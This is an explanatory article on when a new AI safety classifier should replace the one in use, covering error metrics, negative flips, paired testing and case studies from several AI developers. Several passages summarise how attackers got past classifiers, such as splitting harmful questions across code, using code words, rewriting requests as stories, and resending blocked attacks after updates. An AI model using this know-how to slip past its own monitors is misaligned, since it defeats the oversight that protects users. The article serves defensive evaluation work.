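# When a new safety classifier should replace the one in use: overall accuracy, worst-checkpoint behaviour and the severity of new errors

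## What is decided when a safety classifier is replaced

A safety classifier, also called a detector or monitor, is a model that sorts another AI system's traffic into harmful and harmless. Companies that offer chatbots and coding agents run these classifiers alongside the main model because some people have always found ways around its training to refuse harmful requests. When a new version of the classifier is ready, someone has to decide whether it should replace the current one.

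The classifier now in use is the incumbent and the new one is the challenger. Promotion means replacing the incumbent with the challenger. A promotion rule, fixed before anyone sees the results, sets out when the developer will promote the challenger, reject it or hold it for more evidence. No published standard seems to cover this whole decision, so anyone writing a rule has to borrow from research on model updates and classifier monitoring, and from medical testing and statistics.

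### Where the classifier sits and how it reaches a verdict

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gate. The application sends each prompt and the model's response to the classifier, which returns "safe" or "unsafe", and the application then passes or blocks the pair. The paper also points out that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the deployed classifier flags. If that is right, replacing the classifier also changes the working definition of "unsafe" for everyone who uses the application.

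Developers place classifiers at several points. Some read the request before the main model answers. Others read the answer as the main model produces it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how the large AI companies screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic's output classifier scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and stops the reply once the score gets too high. Developers can also monitor the main model's own conduct. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools.

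A cheaper kind of classifier, called a probe, is a small model trained on activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally while it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main model produces its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas checking every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double it. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination used the language model for less than a tenth of the traffic and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

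A classifier usually produces a score, then flags the content if the score is above a cut-off called the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free screening service, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the harm is severe.

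The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of model. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless traffic, so two classifiers are hard to compare until their thresholds are set on some common basis. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned an older and a newer Anthropic design to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how hard they were to break.

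### Two kinds of error

A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful item that the classifier passes. A wrongful block, or false positive, is a harmless item that the classifier flags. "Block" also covers milder responses, such as handing a flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this handoff in June 2026. Anthropic soon fixed that error.

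Two rates follow from the two errors:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

The rates of false alarms and missed attacks depend on the test items as well as the classifier. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A developer could therefore make this probe look much better or worse by changing only the test set.

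Prevalence, the share of harmful items in the traffic, depends only on the traffic. Test sets usually contain a larger share on purpose, because harmful requests are so rare that a test set mirroring real traffic would include too few to measure recall. This distortion can carry over into a classifier's scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half not. A Perspective score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten such comments on a real forum are toxic.

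### How a replacement differs from a first release

Nearly any competent classifier looks good when the alternative is having none. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers, trained on synthetic examples written to a list of allowed and forbidden content, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) from 86% to 4.4%. A replacement has to improve on a classifier that already stops most attacks, so its gains will be smaller, and it may miss attacks that the old one stopped.

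The measured improvement also depends on which incumbent the new system is compared with. Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. In their side-by-side comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put the last-generation system's rate at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Deciding whether to replace a classifier requires the refusal rate of the incumbent as it runs now, measured on the traffic the new classifier would face.

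Replacing a classifier also affects the people and systems that rely on its behaviour. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a record of changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a public toxicity benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues accept that there was good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. The later version may well have been the better classifier, but it still upset results that other people had built on the earlier one. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Perspective's maintainers had told users that scores might change unannounced, and urges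 them to number their versions and notify users consistently. OpenAI similarly warns that customers whose own policies use its moderation scores may have to recalibrate as it upgrades the model. For example, a customer who sends everything scoring above 0.7 to a human reviewer could find the review queue doubled or empty after an upgrade that improved accuracy.

These are reasons to keep the current classifier, and a developer often can, but a classifier left unchanged can miss more jailbreaks over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data are old by the standards of the field and cover only general-purpose jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Piet and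 colleagues also assumed that attackers do not try to evade this detector specifically. If attackers did, the miss rate would presumably rise faster.

Sometimes the classifier in use will be shut down whether or not its replacement is better. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration.

Waiting is easier when a developer already has a classifier. The developer can run the new one in shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic while the current classifier keeps making the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month, starting in December 2025, to learn how often their new system would refuse real users. A developer with no classifier would have left its users' traffic unscreened during that month.

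### What prompts a replacement

New attacks are the obvious reason to replace a classifier. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and further testing found two ways to evade them. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The coded answer looked harmless without the question, which the output classifier did not receive. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. People paid to break the system then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but the new design cost 50% more to run.

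The next reason for change was therefore the amount of computing required. The team used a lighter classifier to screen every exchange and ran the heavier one only on suspicious exchanges, then replaced the lighter classifier with a probe. By their measurements, the final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the last-generation system did. It was also the hardest to break of those they tested. It refused 0.050% of production traffic, slightly more than the 0.036% refused by the two-stage version without the probe, which needed about eight times as much computing. Under a rule against any increase in refusals, the team would have had to keep that version.

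Too many wrongful blocks can also force a replacement, often together with a change of policy. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately broad biology classifiers because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier with advice from experts, and retrained and retested it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. That figure comes from the company's own testing and counts all fallbacks, including some that were presumably right. Sandoval and Topcu treat mismatch between a classifier and its deployer's policy as a standing problem, because a classifier learns the policy reflected in its training data and the organisation that deploys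 it may want a different one. They also warn that retraining can cause regression, where the classifier gets worse at something it used to do well.

The cyber safeguards on the same model had changed in the opposite direction a few weeks earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government placed export controls on it, and restored access on July 1. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* attributes the suspension to Amazon finding a way around the cyber protections. The restored model had a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic conceded flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A developer may knowingly adopt a classifier that is worse on one kind of error if it thinks reducing the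 other kind is urgent enough.

The remaining occasion for replacing a classifier is a change of monitored model. The probe in Anthropic's production system reads the activations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model computes different activations, so it needs a newly trained probe. A classifier that reads only text will still run on a new model's output, but it may not perform as well. Between model changes, the classifier can be changed on its own. Piet and colleagues count this among the advantages of a separate detector, because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive.

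### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer tests its current safety classifier and a possible replacement on the same 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 harmless. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses false-positive rates far higher than a large chatbot service would tolerate.

| | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 920 |
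| Missed harms | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless items passed (of 9,000) | 8,730 | 8,820 |
| Wrongful blocks | 270 | 180 |
| Recall | 90% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 2% |
| Accuracy (correct verdicts out of 10,000) | 96.3% | 97.4% |

Prevalence in this test set is 10%. Suppose that in live traffic only one item in 1,000 is harmful, and that each classifier keeps the same recall and false-positive rate. Out of a million items, the incumbent would then catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly block 29,970 others. The challenger would catch 920 and wrongly block 19,980. About 97% of the incumbent's flags and 96% of the challenger's would be mistakes. Accuracy is a poor measure at this prevalence, since a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. But as long as those rates hold, the challenger makes fewer errors of each kind whenever traffic includes both harmful and harmless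 items, because it has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate.

These totals appear to strongly favour promoting the challenger, but they are not enough to settle the decision. They don't show which of its errors are new, meaning errors on items the incumbent had right. They also don't show whether the errors are spread evenly or cluster on one checkpoint (a saved version) of the monitored model. The severity of the 80 missed harms is unknown because the table counts a missed request for a rude joke the same as a missed request for a nerve agent. Every figure also depends on the 10,000 items having been correctly labelled as harmful or harmless.

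## Why a better overall score is not enough

Developers usually compare classifiers on scores like those in the example. Each score is an average, so it can improve while the system that uses the classifier gets worse.

### What the common scores average over

Accuracy averages over every item in the test set and counts each one equally, so it depends heavily on prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate)

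Suppose a new classifier cuts the false-positive rate from 3% to 1.5% but also lowers recall from 90% to 50%. On a test set that matches live traffic, with one harmful item in 1,000, accuracy rises from 97.0% to 98.5%, but missed harms rise from 100 to 500 per million items.

A test set with too many harmful items distorts the comparison the other way. Suppose half the test items are harmful, and a challenger raises recall from 90% to 96% while its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. Accuracy on the test set rises from 94.5% to 96.5%. In live traffic it would fall from 99.0% to 97.0%, because the challenger would block 333 more harmless items for each extra harmful one it caught. A developer might accept that trade for the gravest harms, but couldn't see it from the test score.

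F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. It equals 2C / (2C + W + M), where C is the number of harmful items caught, W the number of wrongful blocks and M the number of missed harms. Harmless items that the classifier correctly passes don't enter the formula, so a classifier that never flags anything scores zero. F1 still varies with prevalence. In the earlier example, the incumbent scores 0.83 and the challenger 0.88 on the test set, but they would score 0.06 and 0.08 on traffic with one harmful item in 1,000.

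F1 also pools every kind of harm, so a gain in an easy category can outweigh a loss in a hard one. Suppose the 1,000 harmful test items consist of 800 insults and 200 requests for help with weapons, and the incumbent catches 720 insults and 180 weapons requests. The challenger could reach its total of 920 by catching 770 insults and 150 weapons requests. F1 would still rise from 0.83 to 0.88 and overall recall from 90% to 92%, but missed weapons requests would rise from 20 to 50.

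The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, is a classifier's average recall across all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Prevalence doesn't affect it, which is an advantage over accuracy and F1. But nobody would run a chatbot at most of the false-positive rates included in the average.

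A new classifier can have a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) than the incumbent and still miss more harmful items at the false-positive rate a service uses. For example, an incumbent might catch 80% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a challenger catches 50% at that rate and 95% at a rate of 5%. If straight lines connect these points to each other and to the ends of each curve, the incumbent's AUC is 0.90 and the challenger's is 0.96. But a service that can block no more than 0.1% of harmless traffic would go from missing 20% of harmful items to missing 50% if it switched to the challenger.

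AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold the system uses. If a developer halves every score a classifier produces, the ranking of items doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but a threshold of 0.7 then flags nothing. Although retraining rarely shifts scores so uniformly, it can still shift them. A challenger that ranks items better but scores them lower will miss more harm if it is used with the incumbent's threshold.

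Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids both of these problems. The developer sets each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flags an agreed share of harmless test items, say 0.1%, and compares recall there. Of the four scores, this one is closest to how developers run classifiers. But it averages over the harmful test items, so it can hide a lost category just as F1 can, and it also depends on which harmless items the developer used to set the threshold. Suppose those items were all everyday conversation, while a tenth of live traffic is harmless questions about computer security. Both classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of the everyday conversation, but the incumbent flags 1% of the security questions and the challenger 5%. The challenger can have the higher recall and still triple wrongful blocks in live traffic, from 0.19% to 0.59%. The probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged harmless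 security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so differences of that size do occur.

### Introduced and repaired errors

A more careful choice of test items and thresholds would fix much of this. To learn whether the challenger's mistakes are new, the developer has to run both classifiers on the same items and compare them item by item. An introduced error is an item that the incumbent got right and the challenger gets wrong. A repaired error is an item that the incumbent got wrong and the challenger gets right. Suppose the 10,000 items in the example sort as follows:

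| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,540 | 90 (introduced) | 9,630 |
| Incumbent wrong | 200 (repaired) | 170 | 370 |
| Total | 9,740 | 260 | 10,000 |

Call the number of items that both classifiers got right *a*, the introduced errors *b*, the repaired errors *c* and the total *N*. The incumbent's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the challenger's is (a + c)/N. Subtracting one from the other removes *a*:

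accuracy gain = (a + c)/N − (a + b)/N = c/N − b/N

The gain in accuracy is the repaired share minus the introduced share. Here that is 2.0% minus 0.9%, or 1.1 points. The same subtraction works for each kind of error:

| | Missed harms | Wrongful blocks | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 | 270 | 370 |
| Repaired | −50 | −150 | −200 |
| Introduced | +30 | +60 | +90 |
| Challenger | 80 | 180 | 260 |

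So 30 of the challenger's 80 missed harms are items that the incumbent would have caught. Nobody could have worked that out from the two accuracy figures, because 96.3% for the incumbent and 97.4% for the challenger are compatible with any number of introduced errors from 0 to 260. The challenger could have corrected 110 of the incumbent's mistakes without introducing any, or corrected all of the incumbent's mistakes and introduced 260 new ones.

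The identity also reduces the labelling needed to compare two classifiers. A safety classifier gives one of two verdicts, so whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one is right. In the example they disagree on 290 items. A developer who finds the correct labels for those 290 can calculate the exact accuracy gain without checking the 9,710 items on which the classifiers agree. This matters most in shadow deployment, where nobody has labelled the traffic. Checking the disagreements doesn't measure how much harm both classifiers miss, but those shared misses lower both accuracy scores equally. Statisticians use the same two counts, errors fixed and errors introduced, to test whether a gain could be due to chance.

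### The negative flip rate

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of introduced errors divided by the number of test items. In the example with 10,000 items, the rate is 0.9%. The paper is about image recognition, and its opening example is a photo collection whose new software mislabels pictures that the old software labelled correctly.

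Yan and colleagues measured the rate for several kinds of update on ImageNet, a large public set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. They reported the error rates and negative flips. The repaired share in the last column is calculated from the identity.

| Change from old model to new | Old error rate | New error rate | Introduced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
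| Twice as many training images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Larger network of a similar design | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Larger network of a different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |

With the larger network of a similar design, the update introduced roughly one error for every two it corrected. These models have much higher error rates than a good safety classifier, so their negative flip rates don't carry over. A negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, which is 2.6% in the running example. To compare updates across different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models erred independently. That expected rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In the running example it is 96.3% times 2.6%, or about 2.5%, so the challenger introduced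 36% as many errors as an unrelated classifier of equal accuracy would have. The ImageNet network they trained twice scored 30% on this measure.

They then tried to train new models that make fewer new mistakes, an aim they called positive-congruent training. Giving more weight to the training images that the old model had right helped only a little, bringing the rate for the retrained network from 6.44% to 5.72%. Their own method builds on distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Plain distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with everything else. Their version, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective whenever the new model's output moves away from the old model's, and makes the penalty larger on images that the old model classified correctly:

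penalty = (α + β if the old model was right) × distance between the two outputs

With α at 1 and β at 5, training gives six times as much weight to copying the old model on examples it got right as on those it got wrong. The negative flip rate fell to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The results are sensitive to both values. With β at 20, the error rate rose to 33.55% and the negative flip rate to 6.94%, which is worse than with no treatment. With α at 0, so that the new model copied the old one only where it had been right, the negative flip rate fell only to 5.25%.

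Focal distillation reduces new errors but also repairs fewer old ones. On the update to a larger network of a similar design, it cut introduced errors from 4.89% to 2.92% of images, but the new model's overall error rate was 26.53% instead of 25.85%. By the identity, repaired errors therefore fell from 9.28% to 6.63%. The new model gave up about four repairs for every three new errors it avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if a new error is more than about a third worse than an old one, which seems unlikely for photographs unless people had built something that relied on the old labels.

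Averaging worked better. When Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new models with averages of 16 networks each, the negative flip rate was 1.70%, and it kept falling as they added networks even after accuracy had levelled off. They considered this too computationally demanding for large systems. That may be less of a problem for probes that need little compute, but Yan and colleagues tested only image networks.

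The negative flip rate is also an average and shares some of accuracy's faults. It counts new missed harms and new wrongful blocks equally, and it changes with the prevalence of harmful items. If the example's challenger were deployed on traffic with one harmful item in 1,000, it would introduce about 6,690 errors per million items, only 30 of them missed harms. A second challenger could have a much lower negative flip rate and introduce ten times as many missed harms. A promotion rule for safety classifiers needs separate counts of new missed harms and new wrongful blocks before anyone decides how to weight them.

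### Why equally accurate classifiers differ item by item

The retrained network in the table had almost the same error rate as the old one, yet it made new errors on 6.44% of images. Yan and colleagues found the same with a larger network, ResNet-152. Two copies that differed only in their random starting values both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips split evenly between better and worse, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

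Training reduces a classifier's average error but doesn't constrain which errors remain. A neural network has a vast number of internal settings, and many combinations of them give about the same average error. The combination a training run reaches depends on its random starting values and on other choices that have little to do with the task. Easy items are classified correctly in every run, but items near the boundary between two categories are classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

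Checking only the items where the classifier is unsure can miss some of the introduced errors. Yan and colleagues estimated the model's uncertainty for each image and found that flipped images tended to be uncertain, but the estimate didn't separate them cleanly from the rest. Training both versions from the same pretrained network doesn't prevent flips either. When they did this on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the negative flip rate was still 7.77%. Many safety classifiers start from an existing language model, so their developers should expect some flips from retraining alone.

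Updates that add categories are worse. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to shrinking margins. An image's margin is the raw score the model gives to the correct category minus the highest raw score it gives to any other. Fitting more categories into the same space shrinks these margins, so a small shift in a boundary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In their ImageNet experiment, adding categories raised the error rate on the old ones from 25.55% to 28.40% and produced a negative flip rate of 9.15%.

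Ricci and colleagues' remedy is to add a constant to the raw scores of the new categories during training. The model can then classify an image from an old category correctly only if it learns to score that category well above the new ones. They remove the constant after training. Used alone, this method leaves the model weak on the new categories, so they also train it to copy the old model where that model was right, and a separate network trained on all the categories in the ordinary way. The negative flip rate fell to about 6%, against 7.2% to 8.1% for the methods of Yan and colleagues on the same task. One version also had a slightly lower overall error rate than an ordinary new model, 32.76% against 32.88%, so in this case reducing new errors did not lower accuracy.

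The nearest equivalent for a safety classifier is a policy change that adds a new kind of harm. The match is loose because the classifier still has only two labels, harmful and harmless. But training it on the new harm can change how it labels content related to the old ones, and a test set made up mainly of examples of the new harm would not reveal this.

### New weaknesses under attack

A new classifier can also still classify an item correctly but be easier than the old one to fool with an altered version of it. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call this a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They test for it using adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For each test item, they limit how far the attacker may alter it, then search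 separately for an alteration that fools each model. The item counts as a robustness negative flip if the search fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one.

They found such flips in image classifiers that were more robust on average than their predecessors. They also report that very few items are both ordinary negative flips and robustness negative flips. A developer who counts new errors only on unaltered items will therefore miss most of the new weaknesses.

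To reduce both kinds of flip, Angioni and colleagues extended focal distillation to altered images. Their training objective has three parts:

- The model should label altered images correctly.
- It should stay close to a newer, more robust model on all of them.
- It should stay close to the old model on those that failed to fool the old model.

They report that this worked better than simply adding adversarial examples to the method of Yan and colleagues.

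The idea needs some adaptation for jailbreaks. Angioni and colleagues could precisely define a small change to an image, but someone disguising a harmful request may rewrite all of it, so limiting the size of the change makes little sense. Limiting effort is more natural. Testers could get the same number of attempts to reword each harmful request against each classifier, and the developer would list the requests that got past only the challenger. Reusing old attacks isn't enough for this, because people developed them against older classifiers. A count of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, such as the one Anthropic used for its newer design, isn't enough either, because it can halve while a few requests that nobody could previously disguise become easy to disguise.

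Luck makes this hard to measure. Suppose a search succeeds one time in ten against either classifier, whatever the request. Then 9% of requests will fail against the incumbent and succeed against the challenger even if the two classifiers are identical. Testers would have to repeat the search on each of these requests before calling it a new weakness.

### Do new errors matter if the total falls?

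If every error does the same harm and the traffic stays as it was, the distinction between new and old errors can be ignored, because by the identity the change in total harm depends only on the net change in the number of errors. Someone harmed by a missed attack is no better off if the previous classifier would have missed it too, and a developer who keeps the current classifier to avoid 90 new errors also keeps 200 old ones.

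Once people have adapted to the classifier in use, a new error can do more harm than a familiar one. Yan and colleagues argue that new mistakes can break downstream systems that process a model's output, and that this is why companies seldom update deployed models. They don't measure this harm. Ricci and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2019) for the related claim that new errors lead to behaviour that human users don't expect. The retraining of Perspective is firmer evidence, since it changed other people's published ranking of 37 language models.

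A developer may adapt to a safety classifier's known errors by adding a second line of defence. Suppose the developer knows that the incumbent misses attacks written as stories, and already sends long stories to human reviewers. The challenger catches 50 harms that the incumbent misses, but the reviewers already catch 40 of these, so the improvement prevents only 10 harms. The challenger also misses 30 harms that the incumbent catches, and no reviewer is looking for those. It therefore misses 20 fewer harms than the incumbent on the test set, but switching to it would let 20 more through in the full system. It might still save the reviewers a good deal of work.

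A test set fixes how often each kind of request appears, but attackers can change that. In the running example, both classifiers miss the same 50 harmful items. The incumbent misses another 50 and the challenger another 30. If requests like those 30 became more than about 1.7 times as common, and nothing else changed, the challenger would miss more harm than the incumbent. An attacker needn't have much skill to cause this. Angioni and colleagues give the example of malware that the old detector caught and the updated one lets through. An attacker can exploit such a gap by resending previously blocked attacks after every update.

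The same reasoning can also favour promoting the challenger. Attackers have had longer to find the incumbent's gaps, so the 50 misses that the challenger repairs may already be the ones they use most. If the developer keeps the incumbent for fear of opening unknown gaps, current attackers can continue to use the known ones. The right choice probably depends on how quickly the developer can find and close new gaps, which is easier with a list of the errors the challenger introduces.

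None of this justifies a rule against all new errors. Yan and colleagues found that even retraining the same network produced negative flips, so such a rule would block almost every replacement. They also point out that copying the old model gives a negative flip rate of zero but improves nothing. The new errors are still worth reviewing, and the developer can read the 30 newly missed harms in an afternoon.

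### OpenAI's image classifier

A recent replacement shows how developers tend to report these comparisons. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents it alongside new warnings for users and support for police investigators. The classifier looks for images not yet catalogued, which tools that match uploads against databases of known material can't find.

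OpenAI compared its new tool with its existing one on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new tool would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* gives the same figures and describes the evaluations as early and internal.

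The doubled likelihood follows from the other two parts of the claim, that the classifier raises far fewer flags and finds about as many abusive images. If it finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right. That would still be a large improvement, because reviewers have to look at every flagged image and the work is distressing.

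However, both parts are totals, so they don't show which errors the new classifier introduces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which 200 are abusive, and the new classifier flags 520, of which 200 are abusive. The published figures would be the same whether or not these are the same 200 images. If they are, reviewers see 480 fewer harmless images and the new classifier misses none of the abusive images that the existing tool would have found. If only 150 are the same, it misses 50 of those images and finds 50 others.

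The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier has sections on the online evaluation and on how the company selected the launch version. An organisation thinking of switching should look there for the overlap between the two tools, and ask OpenAI for it if it is missing. Anyone who ran the two tools side by side already has records of the images that the existing tool flagged, a reviewer confirmed as abusive and the new classifier passed, although nobody knows how many abusive images both tools missed.

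The model card also breaks the classifier's results down by group. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall figure could hide this gap. If a tenth of the test images carried the Black tag and the classifier caught 88% of the others, overall recall would be 85%. The breakdown covers only the new classifier, so an organisation would need the same breakdown for its existing tool to tell whether the replacement widened or narrowed the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers don't publish model cards for their classifiers, which makes it impossible to tell whether competing products do better.

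Customers have therefore had little evidence to judge a classifier by. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes safety engineers who typically can't find out how a vendor's classifier performs on AI-generated material, on video rather than still images, or across skin tones. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the new classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI, another partner, said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. A third company can't predict its own results from either figure, because fal and invideo AI have different traffic and counted different outcomes. It would have to run the old and new classifiers on its own uploads and look at the images they classify differently.

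## How much evidence a replacement needs

A developer that runs the old and new classifiers on the same uploads can count the errors that the new one fixes and the errors that it introduces. If the new classifier fixes more errors than it introduces, it did better on that sample, though it might do worse on the next. The developer has to decide how large the difference must be before it counts as evidence that the new classifier is better.

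### Why both classifiers need the same test items

In the running example, recall rises from 90% to 92% on 1,000 harmful items. Suppose the developer had instead tested each classifier on its own random sample of 1,000. One sample might happen to be harder than the other. The standard error of the gain, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it, would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 1.3 points

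A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gain, so here it would run from −0.5 to +4.5 points, a range that includes a small loss.

When both classifiers score the same items, a hard sample pulls both results down together, and much of the error cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula: the variance of the difference between two average scores is the sum of their separate variances minus twice their covariance. For right-or-wrong verdicts, with *b* introduced errors, *c* repaired errors and *n* items, the standard error is

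√((b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²) / √n

If both classifiers score the same 1,000 harmful items and the new one introduces 30 errors and repairs 50, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.9 points. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, which excludes a loss. With separate samples, each sample would have to be about twice as large to give the same precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice because it requires nothing extra.

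### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired verdicts is one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites work by Dietterich that found it preferable to a test of the difference between two proportions. It uses only the items on which the classifiers disagree. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a repaired error as an introduced one, like a coin toss. The test measures how surprising the actual split would then be:

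χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c)

If the classifiers were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. In the example, the challenger introduces 90 errors and repairs 200 across all 10,000 items, so the value is 110²/290, or 41.7. Chance would produce a value at least that large far less than once in a million tests. On the harmful items alone, the challenger introduces 30 errors and repairs 50, so the value is 20²/80, or 5.0. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 2.5% of the time. The evidence that the challenger misses less harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes fewer errors overall.

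A challenger can even come out ahead on the overall test while missing more harm. Suppose the harmful counts were reversed, with 50 errors introduced and 30 repaired. Recall would fall from 90% to 88%, but the totals would be 110 errors introduced and 180 repaired, and χ² would still be 16.9. A developer who cares about missed harms has to test the harmful items separately.

The 9,710 items on which the classifiers agree don't affect the result. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one, and the test ignores the other 11. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, nine changes would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 3.9% of the time. Even a few disagreements can therefore be evidence if enough of them favour the same method.

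When the two classifiers disagree on only a few items, the version of the test matters. The formula above is an approximation, and the traditional advice is to use an exact calculation for small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test usually gave false positives less than 3% of the time, so it also missed many real differences. The approximate test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by much. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the harmful items in the example, the exact version gives a p-value of 3.3% and mid-p gives 2.6%. In a cancer treatment trial they reanalysed, the two versions fell on opposite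 sides of 5%, with 5.3% for exact and 3.5% for mid-p, so a promotion rule should name its version in advance.

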